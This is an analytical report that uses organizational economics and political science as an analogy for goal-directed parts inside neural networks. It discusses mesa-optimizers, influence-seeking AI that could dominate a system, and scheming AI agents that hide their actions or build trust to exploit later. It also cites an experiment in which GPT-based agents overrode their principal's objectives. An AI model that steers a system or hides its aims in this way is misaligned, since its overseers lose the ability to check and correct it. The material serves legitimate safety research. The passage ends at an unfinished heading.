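# Small units that steer large organizations, as an analogy for optimizers inside neural networks

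## The comparison and the question it is meant to answer

Many organizations run mostly on routine. Clerks apply rules, departments repeat last year's budget, and few people try to steer the whole organization toward a particular goal. In some of these organizations, a small group such as a planning staff, a single division or an organized faction has nonetheless set the direction of the whole. AI safety researchers have used such cases to think about neural networks, the trained programs behind today's AI systems. If nine-tenths of a network follows learned habits and one-tenth plans, can the planning part determine what the whole network does?

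The ratio is a figure of speech, since nobody has measured one. The unit is the small group in an organization that has a goal of its own. The routine majority is everyone else, who follow procedure and have no settled aim on the matter. Steering means shifting what the whole organization does in a direction the unit has chosen.

### Networks and how training shapes them

A neural network is a long calculation built from many small steps of the same kind. Each step, called a neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function outputs zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, so each layer turns one list of numbers into another. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, writes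 a layer as $x_{i+1} = f(W_i x_i)$, where $x_i$ is the list of numbers at layer $i$, $W_i$ is the table of weights (with the constants folded in) and $f$ is the simple function.

No single neuron of the simplest type can compute the logical rule "one or the other, but not both", but three wired together can. The first outputs 1 unless both inputs are on, the second outputs 1 if at least one input is on, and the third outputs 1 only when the first two both do. Hanada shows that the same method extends to any logic circuit, and so to any computer program. A network could therefore contain a planning program, though this does not establish whether training would ever produce one.

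Engineers choose a cost function, which measures how badly the network does on a set of examples, and a procedure called gradient descent automatically adjusts the weights to lower it. Hanada compares this to searching for the lowest point on a hillside in complete darkness with only a ball. The searcher puts the ball down, lets it roll a little, stops it, and repeats. The ball's position stands for the current weights and its height for the cost. Each step changes each weight $\theta_i$ by $-\epsilon\,\partial J/\partial\theta_i$, where $J$ is the cost and $\epsilon$ is a small step size. The ball may come to rest in a dip that is not the lowest one.

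Each training step changes every weight at once, by an amount that depends on the current values of the others. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) conclude from this, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, that machinery that is useful only in combination with other machinery will tend to develop after it. A company can set up a planning staff and work out later what to do with it, but a planning part in a network would have to lower the loss, or at least not raise it much, from its first faint version onward, given whatever the rest of the network was already doing.

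### Optimizers and heuristics

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of options (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Whether a system qualifies depends on how it works, regardless of its results. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search. Its designer did the searching, by considering possible ways to close a bottle.

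A heuristic is closer to the bottle cap. It is a fixed response that works well in familiar cases and involves no search for the best option. Training readily produces heuristics, including bad ones. Hanada notes that an image classifier may learn the rule that snow means dog if several of the photographs of Siberian huskies in its training set have snow in the background.

Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches over weights. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and the criterion by which it selects or adjusts a model is the base objective. Sometimes the trained model may be an optimizer too. They call such a model a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", and the criterion it searches by is its mesa-objective. The two objectives can differ. In their example, an agent learns to find the door in a maze, and every door in training is red, so reaching a door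 and reaching something red earn the same score. In a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, the agent may navigate competently to the furniture.

Tic-tac-toe needs no mesa-optimizer, since a few rules give perfect play. Chess has far too many positions for that. Hubinger and colleagues sketch the trade-off in a formula. Let there be $N$ situations, each needing a different policy, and let $P$ be the total optimization that training can supply, in bits, where one bit halves the field of candidates. Let $x$ be the amount of search the model performs on the spot, and $f(x)$ what it costs training to build that ability. Training then favors

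$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x .$$

The first term represents habit. Training effort that doesn't go into building search goes into tuned responses. These must be spread over all $N$ situations, while search applies in full to whichever situation comes up.

Suppose building search takes $x^2$ bits and $P$ is 47,500 bits, figures chosen only for easy arithmetic. With 100 situations, the best value of $x$ is 50. Training uses 2,500 bits for search and divides the remaining 45,000 into 450 bits of habit per situation, so the network is nine parts habit and one part planning. With 400 situations, the best $x$ is 200, and habit shrinks to about 19 bits per situation.

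Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and concede that many of its assumptions are questionable. The assumption most relevant to steering is that the bits contributed by habit and search simply add up. The formula does not allow for 50 bits of search setting the direction in which 450 bits of habit run.

### Optimization by degrees

That gap matters because there are good reasons to expect networks that are only partly optimizers. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, gives the example of a chess grandmaster with one second to move. The grandmaster probably relies on intuition rather than searching through a tree of possible moves, but years of slow, explicit search shaped that intuition. The post predicts that networks will mostly work this way, through a "complicated stack of heuristics" that borrows pieces from cleaner search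 procedures. On this view, a model's ability to search and plan grows gradually rather than appearing all at once. A summary of Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation" likewise treats computing the best answer on the spot and applying a function learned earlier as two ends of a spectrum, with humans somewhere in between.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, points out in *Selection vs Control* that the definition they use covers search but not control, which is what a thermostat does. When Hubinger and colleagues wrote, nobody had a clear example of a mesa-optimizer. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) has since identified an internal planning process and a learned value function in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

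*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that training can build planning into a network that also contains many heuristics, because planning is an especially flexible way to solve tasks. The paper is responding to the objection that an advanced AI's behavior may come from many competing heuristics, each triggered by context.

When a network is only partly an optimizer, the amount of optimization does not determine its effect. A driver on a familiar road brakes, signals and changes gear by habit, but a moment's thought about the destination determines where those habits lead. On another day, the same driver means to stop at the post office but drives straight home out of habit. The proportion of thought to habit may be the same on both trips. Similarly, a weak or partial optimizer might direct the rest of a network or have no effect on it, depending on how the two are connected.

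### From whole models to parts of models

The comparison with a unit inside an organization goes further than Hubinger and colleagues do. They warn against using "mesa-optimizer" to mean a "subsystem" or "subagent". The term refers to a whole network that implements an optimization process, "not some emergent subagent inside that neural network". This report therefore uses "embedded optimizer" for a goal-directed part inside a network whose other parts are mostly heuristic.

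Hubinger and colleagues can argue that a mesa-optimizer's objective determines what the system's behavior tends toward, because the system computes its behavior by searching on that objective. An embedded optimizer, by contrast, computes only a signal, which other parts of the network then use, alter or ignore. Inferring the network's behavior from the embedded optimizer's objective therefore requires an additional premise, that this part steers the network. Hubinger and colleagues' arguments about when training favors search do not establish that premise. Some researchers also doubt that learned search would be located in any one part of a network.

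The closest precedent for the comparison is *Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), an essay also published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It starts from the fact that an intelligent agent must consist of parts that are not themselves intelligent. An agent may therefore have adversaries inside it as well as outside. The essay sketches a deliberately crude design with one subsystem that forms beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, it may fool the first into reporting good results whatever the facts are.

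Someone asked in the comments how the belief-forming part could ever be too strong. Garrabrant answered that a very capable one might accept a small loss of accuracy, distorting its beliefs so that whatever relied on them gave it more control, which it could then use to make the world more predictable. In an organization, this would be like a forecasting office that begins to arrange the events it forecasts. Neither author takes the picture literally. The essay calls the design "not particularly realistic", and Garrabrant wrote in the comments that a system built along these lines would be much likelier to go wrong in some random direction.

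The essay is more persuasive on why parts with different aims would arise. Splitting a task into subgoals may be the only efficient way to do it, but an agent that builds houses should not contain a part whose only goal is to build stairs. Giving every part the full goal defeats the purpose of splitting the task, and a part with only a fragment of the goal may do better by convincing the rest of the system that it is doing its job than by doing it. A search over a rich space of possible solutions may also find solutions that are themselves optimizers. This last source is the most relevant to neural networks, because no one designs their parts. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a design should not depend on its parts being similarly powerful. They cite generative adversarial networks, pairs of networks that train against each other, because if one gets too far ahead, the other no longer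 receives a useful training signal.

Two replies to the essay argue that the danger is limited. Rohin Shah objected that a subgoal need not come with long-term ambitions. When Shah writes a blog post as a subgoal, he tries to make it good but does not recheck every word to make it as informative as possible, because the goal comes with limits on time and method. A commenter called nostalgebraist described a model whose only output is a choice of which items to show a user, and argued that not much could go wrong even if a superhuman intelligence replaced the model, as long as the output stayed the same. Taken together, the replies imply that a part that steers the whole needs an aim that reaches beyond its task and a wide enough range of outputs to pursue that aim.

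Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, introduced the comparison to corrupt bureaucrats in *What failure looks like* (2019). He describes patterns that seek to expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. These patterns tend to gain influence and can come to dominate a large system unless competition or deliberate suppression stops them. Training may fail to remove them, because scoring well in training is a good way to gain influence. Suppression works only while the suppressor understands more than what it is trying to suppress.

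Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking. One reason to expect it is that a great many goals would lead to it, while the goal the designers intended is a narrow target. But training modifies successful policies a little at a time, so a policy that does roughly the right thing may be in place before influence-seeking is sophisticated enough to score well. His examples are mostly whole AI systems acting in an economy, and Hubinger and colleagues identify them with mesa-optimizers that only pretend to share the base objective, which are also whole models. The essay comes closest to describing a part that takes over its own network when Christiano adds that the concern is the same whether the reasoning occurs within a single computer or across many interacting agents.

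In a comment on *Subsystem Alignment*, a reader with the username bfinn proposed learning directly from organizations. bfinn suggested that business practice and management studies might hold useful examples, such as middle managers with their own agendas who alter the information passing up and down the chain, or recruitment, which is a search for people who will optimize on someone else's behalf. David Manheim, who has written on how measures fail once people use them as targets, replied that the relevant literature assumes the goal can be expressed as a good metric, and that the complexity of management is a hard problem to which nobody has good answers. bfinn conceded that business had probably solved none of this, but argued that it might still show instructive ways for things to go wrong, and that people are unusually good at reasoning about motives, cooperation and conflict.

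Manheim's objection counts against importing solutions but not against the smaller claim. The ease that bfinn mentions does carry a risk, because people who reason easily about motives may also attribute them to a table of weights.

### What the analogy can supply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an argument by analogy as one that starts from known similarities between two systems and concludes that a further feature of the first may also be present in the second. The known similarities are called the positive analogy, the known differences the negative analogy, and the undecided respects the neutral analogy. Organizations and networks are similar in that both consist of many parts that mostly respond in fixed ways and pass their results to one another. They differ in that employees have careers, friends and plans from before they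 were hired, while the parts of a network have none. Whether a small goal-directed part can steer the rest is settled for some organizations but open for networks, so it belongs to the neutral analogy.

An argument of this form can show that an idea deserves investigation without making it probable. The encyclopedia's example of a weak case comes from Thomas Reid, who noted in 1785 that other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the earth does, and thought it "not unreasonable" that they too had inhabitants. His list of similarities was correct but contained little that bears on whether a planet can support life.

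In an earlier dispute, the economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano's fear does not fit the large economic literature on agency failures, the losses that arise when someone delegates a task to an agent with other interests. Carlier and Davidson (2020) responded in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that the literature offers little evidence either way, because its models' conclusions change when small details of the task change. For the most alarming scenarios, the uncertainty lies in the models' starting assumptions, such as whether the person delegating has overlooked a catastrophic action open to the agent. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) has since applied the literature to groups of separate AI agents, which is a more natural use.

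The same limit applies to the history of planning staffs and factions. Even a hundred companies that followed their planners would not let us estimate how likely a given network is to follow an embedded optimizer. But a well-documented case can show how a small unit came to steer an organization and what conditions that required. If a staff steered its company because nobody above it could check its figures, a researcher can look for a part of a network whose signal the later layers rely on and cannot otherwise check.

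## Knowing what the superior does not know

When nobody above a staff can check its figures, the organization has what economists call a principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent who may want something else, and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent knows or does. An employer who cannot see how hard an employee works faces hidden action, also known as moral hazard. A buyer who cannot tell a sound used car from a bad one faces hidden information, or adverse selection.

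*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* illustrates hidden action with a gold mine. A miner finds gold worth either $2,000 or $500. Hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one in three to two in three, but the owner sees only the gold. On a flat wage, the miner has no reason to work hard, so the owner can expect $1,000 of gold. If the owner instead pays $100 for a large find and nothing for a small one, the miner works hard and the owner keeps about $1,433 on average.

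A miner who works hard collects about $67 of bonus on average, and one who doesn't still collects about $33. The bonus therefore motivates hard work only if the effort costs the miner no more than the difference, which is also about $33. An owner who could watch the miner would pay just enough to cover that cost. The rest of the $67 average bonus, at least $33, is an agency rent, which *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* describes as the extra that agents can earn when others cannot see everything they know and do. Competition for the job may not remove this rent, because a rival who accepts too small a bonus will have no reason to work hard.

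The miner takes the rent in money. A unit with aims of its own may prefer to take it in decisions.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but the board may be dominated by top executives, who often approve whatever projects the divisions propose.

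In their model, a superior and a subordinate face at least three possible projects that look alike at the outset. Some would be bad enough that neither party wants to pick blindly. Both investigate, at a cost. The superior learns what every project would yield with probability $E$, and the subordinate does so with probability $e$. A superior who has learned this picks the project with the highest profit, $B$, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate has learned it, the subordinate recommends a personal favorite and the superior accepts. That project brings the superior $\alpha B$ on average, where $\alpha$ measures how far their interests agree, and this is better than doing nothing or guessing. The superior's expected payoff is

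$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E),$$

where $g_P(E)$ is the cost of investigating. The middle term covers the cases in which the subordinate has real authority. They occur with probability $(1-E)e$, although the superior could overrule the subordinate every time.

Each party investigates less when the other investigates more. A superior who investigates a lot, for example, leaves the subordinate less chance to decide anything, and so less reason to investigate. Suppose that $B$ and the subordinate's benefit from the favorite project are both 1, that $\alpha$ is one half, and that investigating costs the subordinate $e^2/2$ and the superior $E^2$. The superior then becomes informed one time in three and the subordinate two times in three, and the subordinate gets the favorite project 44% of the time. If the superior's cost doubles to $2E^2$, perhaps because the superior has more departments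 to supervise, the superior becomes informed only one time in seven and the subordinate six times in seven, and the subordinate prevails 73% of the time. The superior's payoff still rises slightly, from 0.44 to 0.47, because the subordinate finds a worthwhile project more often. A superior who has lost most of the control over a decision may therefore have no reason to want it back.

Aghion and Tirole find that several conditions increase a subordinate's real authority, including an overloaded superior, an urgent decision, and a requirement that several superiors agree before any of them can intervene. Company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it because they have no time left to investigate.

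A subordinate can also make checking harder. Aghion and Tirole consider a subordinate who holds information that would make it easier for the superior to investigate. If the subordinate's interests differ enough from the superior's, the subordinate does better to withhold it. How hard it is to check therefore depends partly on the subordinate's choice, as well as on the superior's workload.

In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, the sociologist Michel Crozier studies organizations through the bargaining between the groups inside them. His best-known case, published in 1963, comes from the factories of a French state monopoly. Rules governed almost everything there except what to do when a machine broke down. Production workers and managers depended on the maintenance workers, who were the only ones able to repair the machines and so had far more power than their rank suggested. The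 maintenance workers protected this power by keeping their methods to themselves, and written repair instructions tended to disappear from the plants. AcaWiki's *The bureaucratic phenomenon*, a summary of the book, quotes Crozier's complaint that earlier theorists had treated workers as cogs in a machine, when a worker also has a head and "is free to play his own game".

The maintenance workers used their power mostly to defend their own position. They did not choose what the monopoly made or where it sold its products. Being indispensable gave them power over others in the factory, but to steer the monopoly they would also have needed a goal for it and a way to use their knowledge to influence its larger decisions.

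### Why experts tend to have an agenda

Aghion and Tirole take the subordinate's aims as given. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) offers a reason why, at least in government, the people with expertise tend to have policy aims of their own. Learning an agency's records, procedures and policy details takes effort, and much of that knowledge is worth little in any other job. In the model, officials are either "zealots", who care about policy, or "slackers", who care only about material rewards. The legislature cannot tell them apart and does not pay extra for expertise.

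The model has two periods. In each, the official sets a policy, and the outcome is that policy plus an unpredictable shock, which can be positive or negative. An official who has made the effort to become an expert sees the shock before choosing. The legislature wants an outcome of 0 and limits the official to policies between $-D$ and $D$, so a larger $D$ means more discretion.

Suppose a zealot wants an outcome of 1, and a shock of $-3$ arrives. An expert with enough discretion sets policy at 4 and gets exactly 1. A non-expert, who expects a shock of zero on average, sets policy at 1 and ends up with $-2$. The expert's outcome is closer to the legislature's own goal, even though the expert pursued only their own preference, so the legislature is willing to give experts more discretion. Gailmard and Patty call the official's gains from this "policy rents", and only zealots value them.

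Slackers never acquire expertise, and they leave after the first period because other jobs pay better. Zealots acquire it only if they expect to use it for long enough. Gailmard and Patty assume that two periods are long enough to make it worthwhile and one is not, so job security matters as well as discretion. The model has two kinds of equilibrium, meaning situations in which nobody gains by acting differently. In one, nobody becomes an expert. In the other, only the zealots do, and they stay. Neither equilibrium produces the "neutral competence" that the designers of the American civil service hoped for, in which experts loyally carry out whatever policy the legislature wants.

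The result depends on some conflict between officials and the legislature, because zealots who shared the legislature's preferences would be loyal experts. It also depends on expertise being at least partly useless in other jobs, since the ordinary labor market rewards skills that people can take with them. Finally, it assumes that the legislature cannot punish an official for bad outcomes, a restriction that Gailmard and Patty suggest relaxing in later work.

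They also find that each zealot is more likely to stay when zealots are rare. A zealot who leaves for a better-paid job is then probably handing the work to someone who does not care about the policy, whereas if zealots were common, the successor would probably care too. A committed minority can therefore keep its expertise without growing.

### When to take advice and when to hand over the decision

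Knowing more does not help a unit steer if nobody believes what it says. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed adviser who sends a message to someone who then acts on it. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares this with letting the adviser decide.

Suppose a head office has to set a budget. The right figure, $\theta$, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the planning staff knows it. The head office wants a budget of $\theta$ and knows that the staff wants $\theta + 0.1$. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual budget and the one it wants.

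Exact reports would not be credible. If the head office took each figure at face value, the staff would add 0.1 to it. If the head office then subtracted 0.1, the staff would add more. Vague reports can be credible because the staff could exaggerate them only by a large amount. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium the staff in effect divide the range into intervals and report only which one contains the true figure.

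With a bias of 0.1, the staff can credibly send two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The head office responds to each by setting the budget at the middle of the interval, 0.15 or 0.65. When $\theta$ is exactly 0.3, the staff wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both budgets, so it is indifferent between the messages. It prefers "below" for any lower $\theta$ and "above" for any higher $\theta$. By the same reasoning, with any number of messages, each interval must be longer than the one before it by four times the bias, which is 0.4 here. Three intervals would need a total length of more than $0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2$, and only 1 is available.

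If the head office decides with no advice, it picks 0.5, and its expected loss is $1/12$, or about 0.083. With the two messages, the expected loss is $(0.3^3 + 0.7^3)/12$, or about 0.031. If it lets the staff decide, every budget is too high by 0.1, and the loss is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The head office therefore does best by letting the staff decide, even though it knows they are biased.

| Bias of the staff | Credible messages | Expected loss with advice | Expected loss if the staff decides |
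|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | None that inform | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.30 | None that inform | 0.083 | 0.090 |

As the bias grows, the messages become less informative, and at 0.25 they stop conveying anything. The head office should still hand over the decision until the bias reaches about 0.289, and beyond that it should guess for itself. This threshold equals the standard deviation of $\theta$, which measures the head office's uncertainty. Similarly, Dessein's general result is that a principal prefers delegating to listening as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

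Limiting the staff's choices helps the head office only a little. With a bias of 0.1, the best ceiling on the budget is 0.9, which lowers the head office's loss from 0.010 to about 0.0087. The staff still gets the budget it wants whenever $\theta$ is below 0.8. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

A staff can sometimes control a decision that the superior has not delegated. If the decision is yes or no and the superior has no information, a staff that recommends "yes" exactly when it wants "yes" gets its way, provided the superior finds the advice worth following. *Accept or Reject* contrasts this case with Dessein's, where the choice runs along a continuous scale and delegation does better than advice when the bias is small. Deimen and Szalay describe an organization with two divisions, in which one reports its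 conclusions but not the observations behind them, and the other takes the advice at face value. There, "the informed party gets its way, regardless of the allocation of formal authority".

The case for delegation weakens when the superior does not know how biased the unit is. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) note that if the bias depends on what the worker privately knows, either delegating or keeping the decision can be better. In their laboratory test of such a case, a manager and a worker faced four possible situations and three projects, and only the worker knew which situation had arisen. In three situations, both preferred the same project. In the fourth, one project paid the manager 120 and the worker 10, another paid the reverse, and a compromise paid each of them 80. Managers could keep the decision and listen to the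 worker, or delegate it and exclude some of the projects.

Managers who delegated excluded more projects when conflict was more likely, as the theory predicts. But managers did not become significantly more or less likely to delegate rather than listen as conflict became more likely, and many kept the decision. They were thus less willing to give up formal authority than Dessein's model suggests. Workers usually told the truth when their interests matched the manager's and distorted their messages when their interests conflicted. The distortion occurred where it could harm the manager most, and a worker's record of honest reports in the other three situations would not have revealed it.

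### Small losses and large amounts of control

Hanson takes reassurance from this literature, arguing in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that if people do twice as much through agents, they should expect to lose roughly twice as much to agency failures. He sees no reason for AI to be different. Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy results, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate, but they have not found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Their models typically assume that agents reason perfectly, and the losses are still modest. Hanson writes that it is far from obvious that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse by choosing more capable advisers.

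Carlier and Davidson reply that Christiano's scenario, which Hanson was criticizing, does not require unusually large rents. AI systems could collect ordinary rents, build up influence, and use it later. If an employee spends honestly earned wages on a gun and shoots the employer, the employer loses a great deal, but economists would not count the loss as an agency rent. Carlier and Davidson also question whether the models cover the relevant cases. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that courts will enforce any contract, which may not hold for a very powerful AI.

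During the dispute, Carlier and Davidson also weakened their claim about the rents themselves. They first wrote that agents will inevitably obtain some, then changed this to say that they could, after the researcher Wei Dai pointed to a standard model in which agents obtain none. Another commenter defended the literature, arguing that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, so economists would have noticed if models that ignore this unawareness were missing much. Carlier and Davidson replied that the economists they had consulted thought little could be learned from models of unawareness.

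Hanson's argument settles less about steering than it seems to. In the budget example, the head office's loss is only 0.01 even though the staff sets every budget, so a small loss is compatible with complete control. The loss stays small because the head office knows the staff's bias and can take the decision back if the bias grows too large. If the head office believes the bias is 0.1 but it is really 0.5, the loss from letting the staff decide is 0.25, three times the loss from guessing. The child monarch in Hanson's example is in a similar position, and may be better off with capable advisers only as long as their aims are roughly what the monarch supposes.

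### Systems of AI agents

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* concerns systems in which one AI model assigns subtasks to others and combines their answers. Each subordinate model works from its own context window, the limited text it can process at once, and the supervisor does not automatically receive that text. The supervisor also cannot read a subordinate's reasons for acting from its weights, and the subordinate may write its explanation of a decision after making it. The supervisor could in principle review everything, but then delegation would save little work.

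The paper uses this to reinterpret scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its principal does not share. A model that secretly works against its instructions today is a case of hidden action. A model that behaves well to gain trust that it plans to use later is a case of hidden information, like the seller of a bad car. The paper recommends the economists' remedies, such as audits, screening and rewards that make honesty worthwhile. It concedes that nobody has clearly defined what a contract with an AI model would be.

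The argument is strongest on the information gap, which follows from how people build these systems. It relies on other research for the claim that models have conflicting aims, and it does not measure how much control a subordinate model gains. A comment on Hanson's essay reports an experiment on conflicting aims, in which Phelps and Ranson found in 2023 that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long superseded, overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. This result shows only that an agent may depart from instructions on its own task. The agent could steer the larger system only if its supervisor also based later decisions on what the agent reports.

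### What the unit needs

A unit can steer through knowledge only if its signal changes its superior's decisions. In the budget example, a staff with a bias of 0.27 knows as much as one with a bias of 0.1. But if the head office keeps the decision, it learns nothing from the more biased staff's messages and picks 0.5 regardless. That staff gets its way only if the head office lets it decide.

The signal must also be hard for the superior to check. Gailmard's *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion* models a legislature that can pay for its own investigations before it delegates, which reduces the official's advantage. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who could investigate without effort would always be informed, and the subordinate would never have real authority. Crozier's maintenance workers would have lost much of their power if the monopoly had taught the machine operators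 to do their own repairs.

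## Choosing the options: planning staffs

When only the staff writes proposals and a superior can only accept or refuse them, the superior can end up doing what the staff wants, even while knowing everything the staff knows, including what it wants. Political scientists call the power to choose which options reach the decision-maker "agenda control."

### One proposal, take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a public agency, called the setter, that proposes a budget to the voters of its district. If a majority refuses, spending falls back to a default that the law has set in advance, such as zero or last year's figure. There is one vote, everyone knows what everyone else wants, and the setter wants to spend as much as possible. The setter may want this out of conviction rather than greed, as when a school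 superintendent sincerely believes that the town needs more schooling than it wants to pay for.

Suppose each voter has an ideal budget and judges any other budget by how far it is from that ideal. A voter then prefers a proposal $x$ to a lower default $q$ if the voter's ideal is above the midpoint between them, $(q+x)/2$. At least half the voters will therefore accept $x$ as long as the midpoint is no higher than the ideal of the median voter, $m$, who has as many voters above as below. (A voter who is indifferent votes yes.) The largest budget that can pass puts the midpoint exactly at $m$:

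$$\frac{q+x}{2} = m, \quad\text{so}\quad x = 2m - q .$$

If the median voter's ideal is 40 and the default is 0, the setter can get up to 80. If the default is 30, the setter can get only 50, and if it is 40, nothing higher will pass. Lupia's *A bridge from extensive form games to spatial models* (2004) works through a version in which the setter also has an ideal point. When the default is 0, a setter whose ideal is 65 would propose 65, since anything up to 80 would pass.

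The setter's power thus comes from how much the voters dislike the default. If the law let the agency spend 30 without a vote, the voters would seem to have lost some control, but the final budget would fall from 80 to 50. Romer and Rosenthal call this result "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". A majority may also approve a budget that every voter thinks is too large. If no voter's ideal is above 60, all of them would rather spend 60 than 80, but the setter doesn't offer 60 as an option.

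The formula depends on voters disliking overspending and underspending equally. Romer and Rosenthal assume only that each voter has one ideal budget and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. They still find that when the default is already below the median voter's ideal, lowering it never reduces the budget the setter can get. However, the voter whose approval the setter needs may no longer be the median voter. In one of their examples, a highway department proposes to demolish an old bridge and build a new one. The worse the old bridge, the more the department can spend on its replacement. A standard cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same size of bridge whatever the old one's condition, as long as a new one was worth building.

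Romer and Rosenthal applied this reasoning to a 1976 bill in Congress that would have made federal agencies justify their programs from zero every five years. The bill's supporters wanted to cut waste, but a default of zero could make an agency stronger if Congress would never let the program lapse and congressional committees were too busy to write alternatives.

School budgets in Oregon later provided a test. The state let each district levy a default amount without a vote, based on its spending in 1916. For many districts this was zero or close to it, so voters who refused a budget risked leaving their schools with almost no money. From 1987 through 1990, districts still wrote the proposals, but the state guaranteed them at least the previous year's spending in dollars if voters refused. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal find in *The twilight of the setter* that this "safety net" sharply limited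 the districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default.

### A series of proposals

When there is only one issue to decide and the default is the median voter's preferred option, the agenda setter has nothing to gain by proposing a change. With several issues, there may be no such default, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four policies and three voters.

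| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

The default is Z, and the setter wants W. The setter first proposes Y, which voters 2 and 3 prefer to Z. The setter then proposes X, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to Y, and finally W, which voters 1 and 3 prefer to X. Three majority votes have moved the group from Z to W, although all three voters prefer Z.

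The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that, when a vote involves several issues, a setter can use such cycles to reach any outcome. He extended the result in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), proving that a chain of majority votes generally connects almost any two outcomes. As in the example, the chain can end at an outcome that everyone likes less than the starting one.

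McKelvey's voters consider each vote without thinking about later ones. Later work found that voters who look ahead can limit the setter's power, but it assumed that the setter must fix the order of proposals in advance. Ali and colleagues let the setter choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. In the last round, the setter can turn Z into Y, Y into X, or X into W. With two rounds left, a default of Z therefore ends at X and a default of Y ends at W. So if the setter proposes Y in the first of three rounds, passing it leads to W and rejecting it leads to X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W, so Y passes and the process still ends at W, even though the voters look ahead.

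This works whenever every outcome except the setter's favorite has an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. In standard models with three or more issues, that is almost always true. A setter who is stuck on one issue may therefore gain by bundling it with others, even settled ones.

In practice, an agenda setter's power is probably more limited. Feld, Grofman and Miller show in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to design an agenda that moves a group toward the center of its members' views than away from it. They expect plausible agendas to produce outcomes near the center.

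### The flying club

Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried agenda control on a real decision when their large flying club had to choose a new fleet of aircraft. As Plott and Levine (1978) recount in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, preliminary meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about which was best. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Levine and Plott, who had preferences of their own and a chance to shape the agenda, broke the choice into a series of questions, each of which eliminated some of the remaining fleets. The club ended up with the kind of fleet the two men wanted.

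A simplified case shows how the order of questions can decide such a vote. Suppose 40 members most want a large fleet of basic planes, 30 want a small fleet of basic planes, and 30 want a small fleet of better planes. The last group's second choice is a large basic fleet, because they think that if the planes must be basic, there should at least be plenty of them. If the chair asks about size first, 60 members vote for a small fleet. The 40 who wanted a large fleet then vote for basic planes, and the small basic fleet wins. If the chair asks about type first, 70 vote for basic planes, and then 70 vote for a large fleet. The members' preferences are the same in both cases, but asking about size first produces a fleet that 70 of the 100 members like less than the large basic one.

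The first agenda fails if members look ahead. The 30 who want better planes can work out that a vote for "small" will lead to the outcome they like least, so they should vote for "large" instead. A show of hands on complete fleets before the first question would give them the information they need. This kind of agenda therefore works best on members who don't know one another's preferences or who answer each question on its own merits.

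After the club's decision, Plott and Levine ran experiments with laboratory committees whose members earned different amounts depending on which option won. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, someone who controls only the agenda appears able to control a group's decision. They did not yet know how wide that range was, or exactly why the method worked.

### The German war plan in 1914

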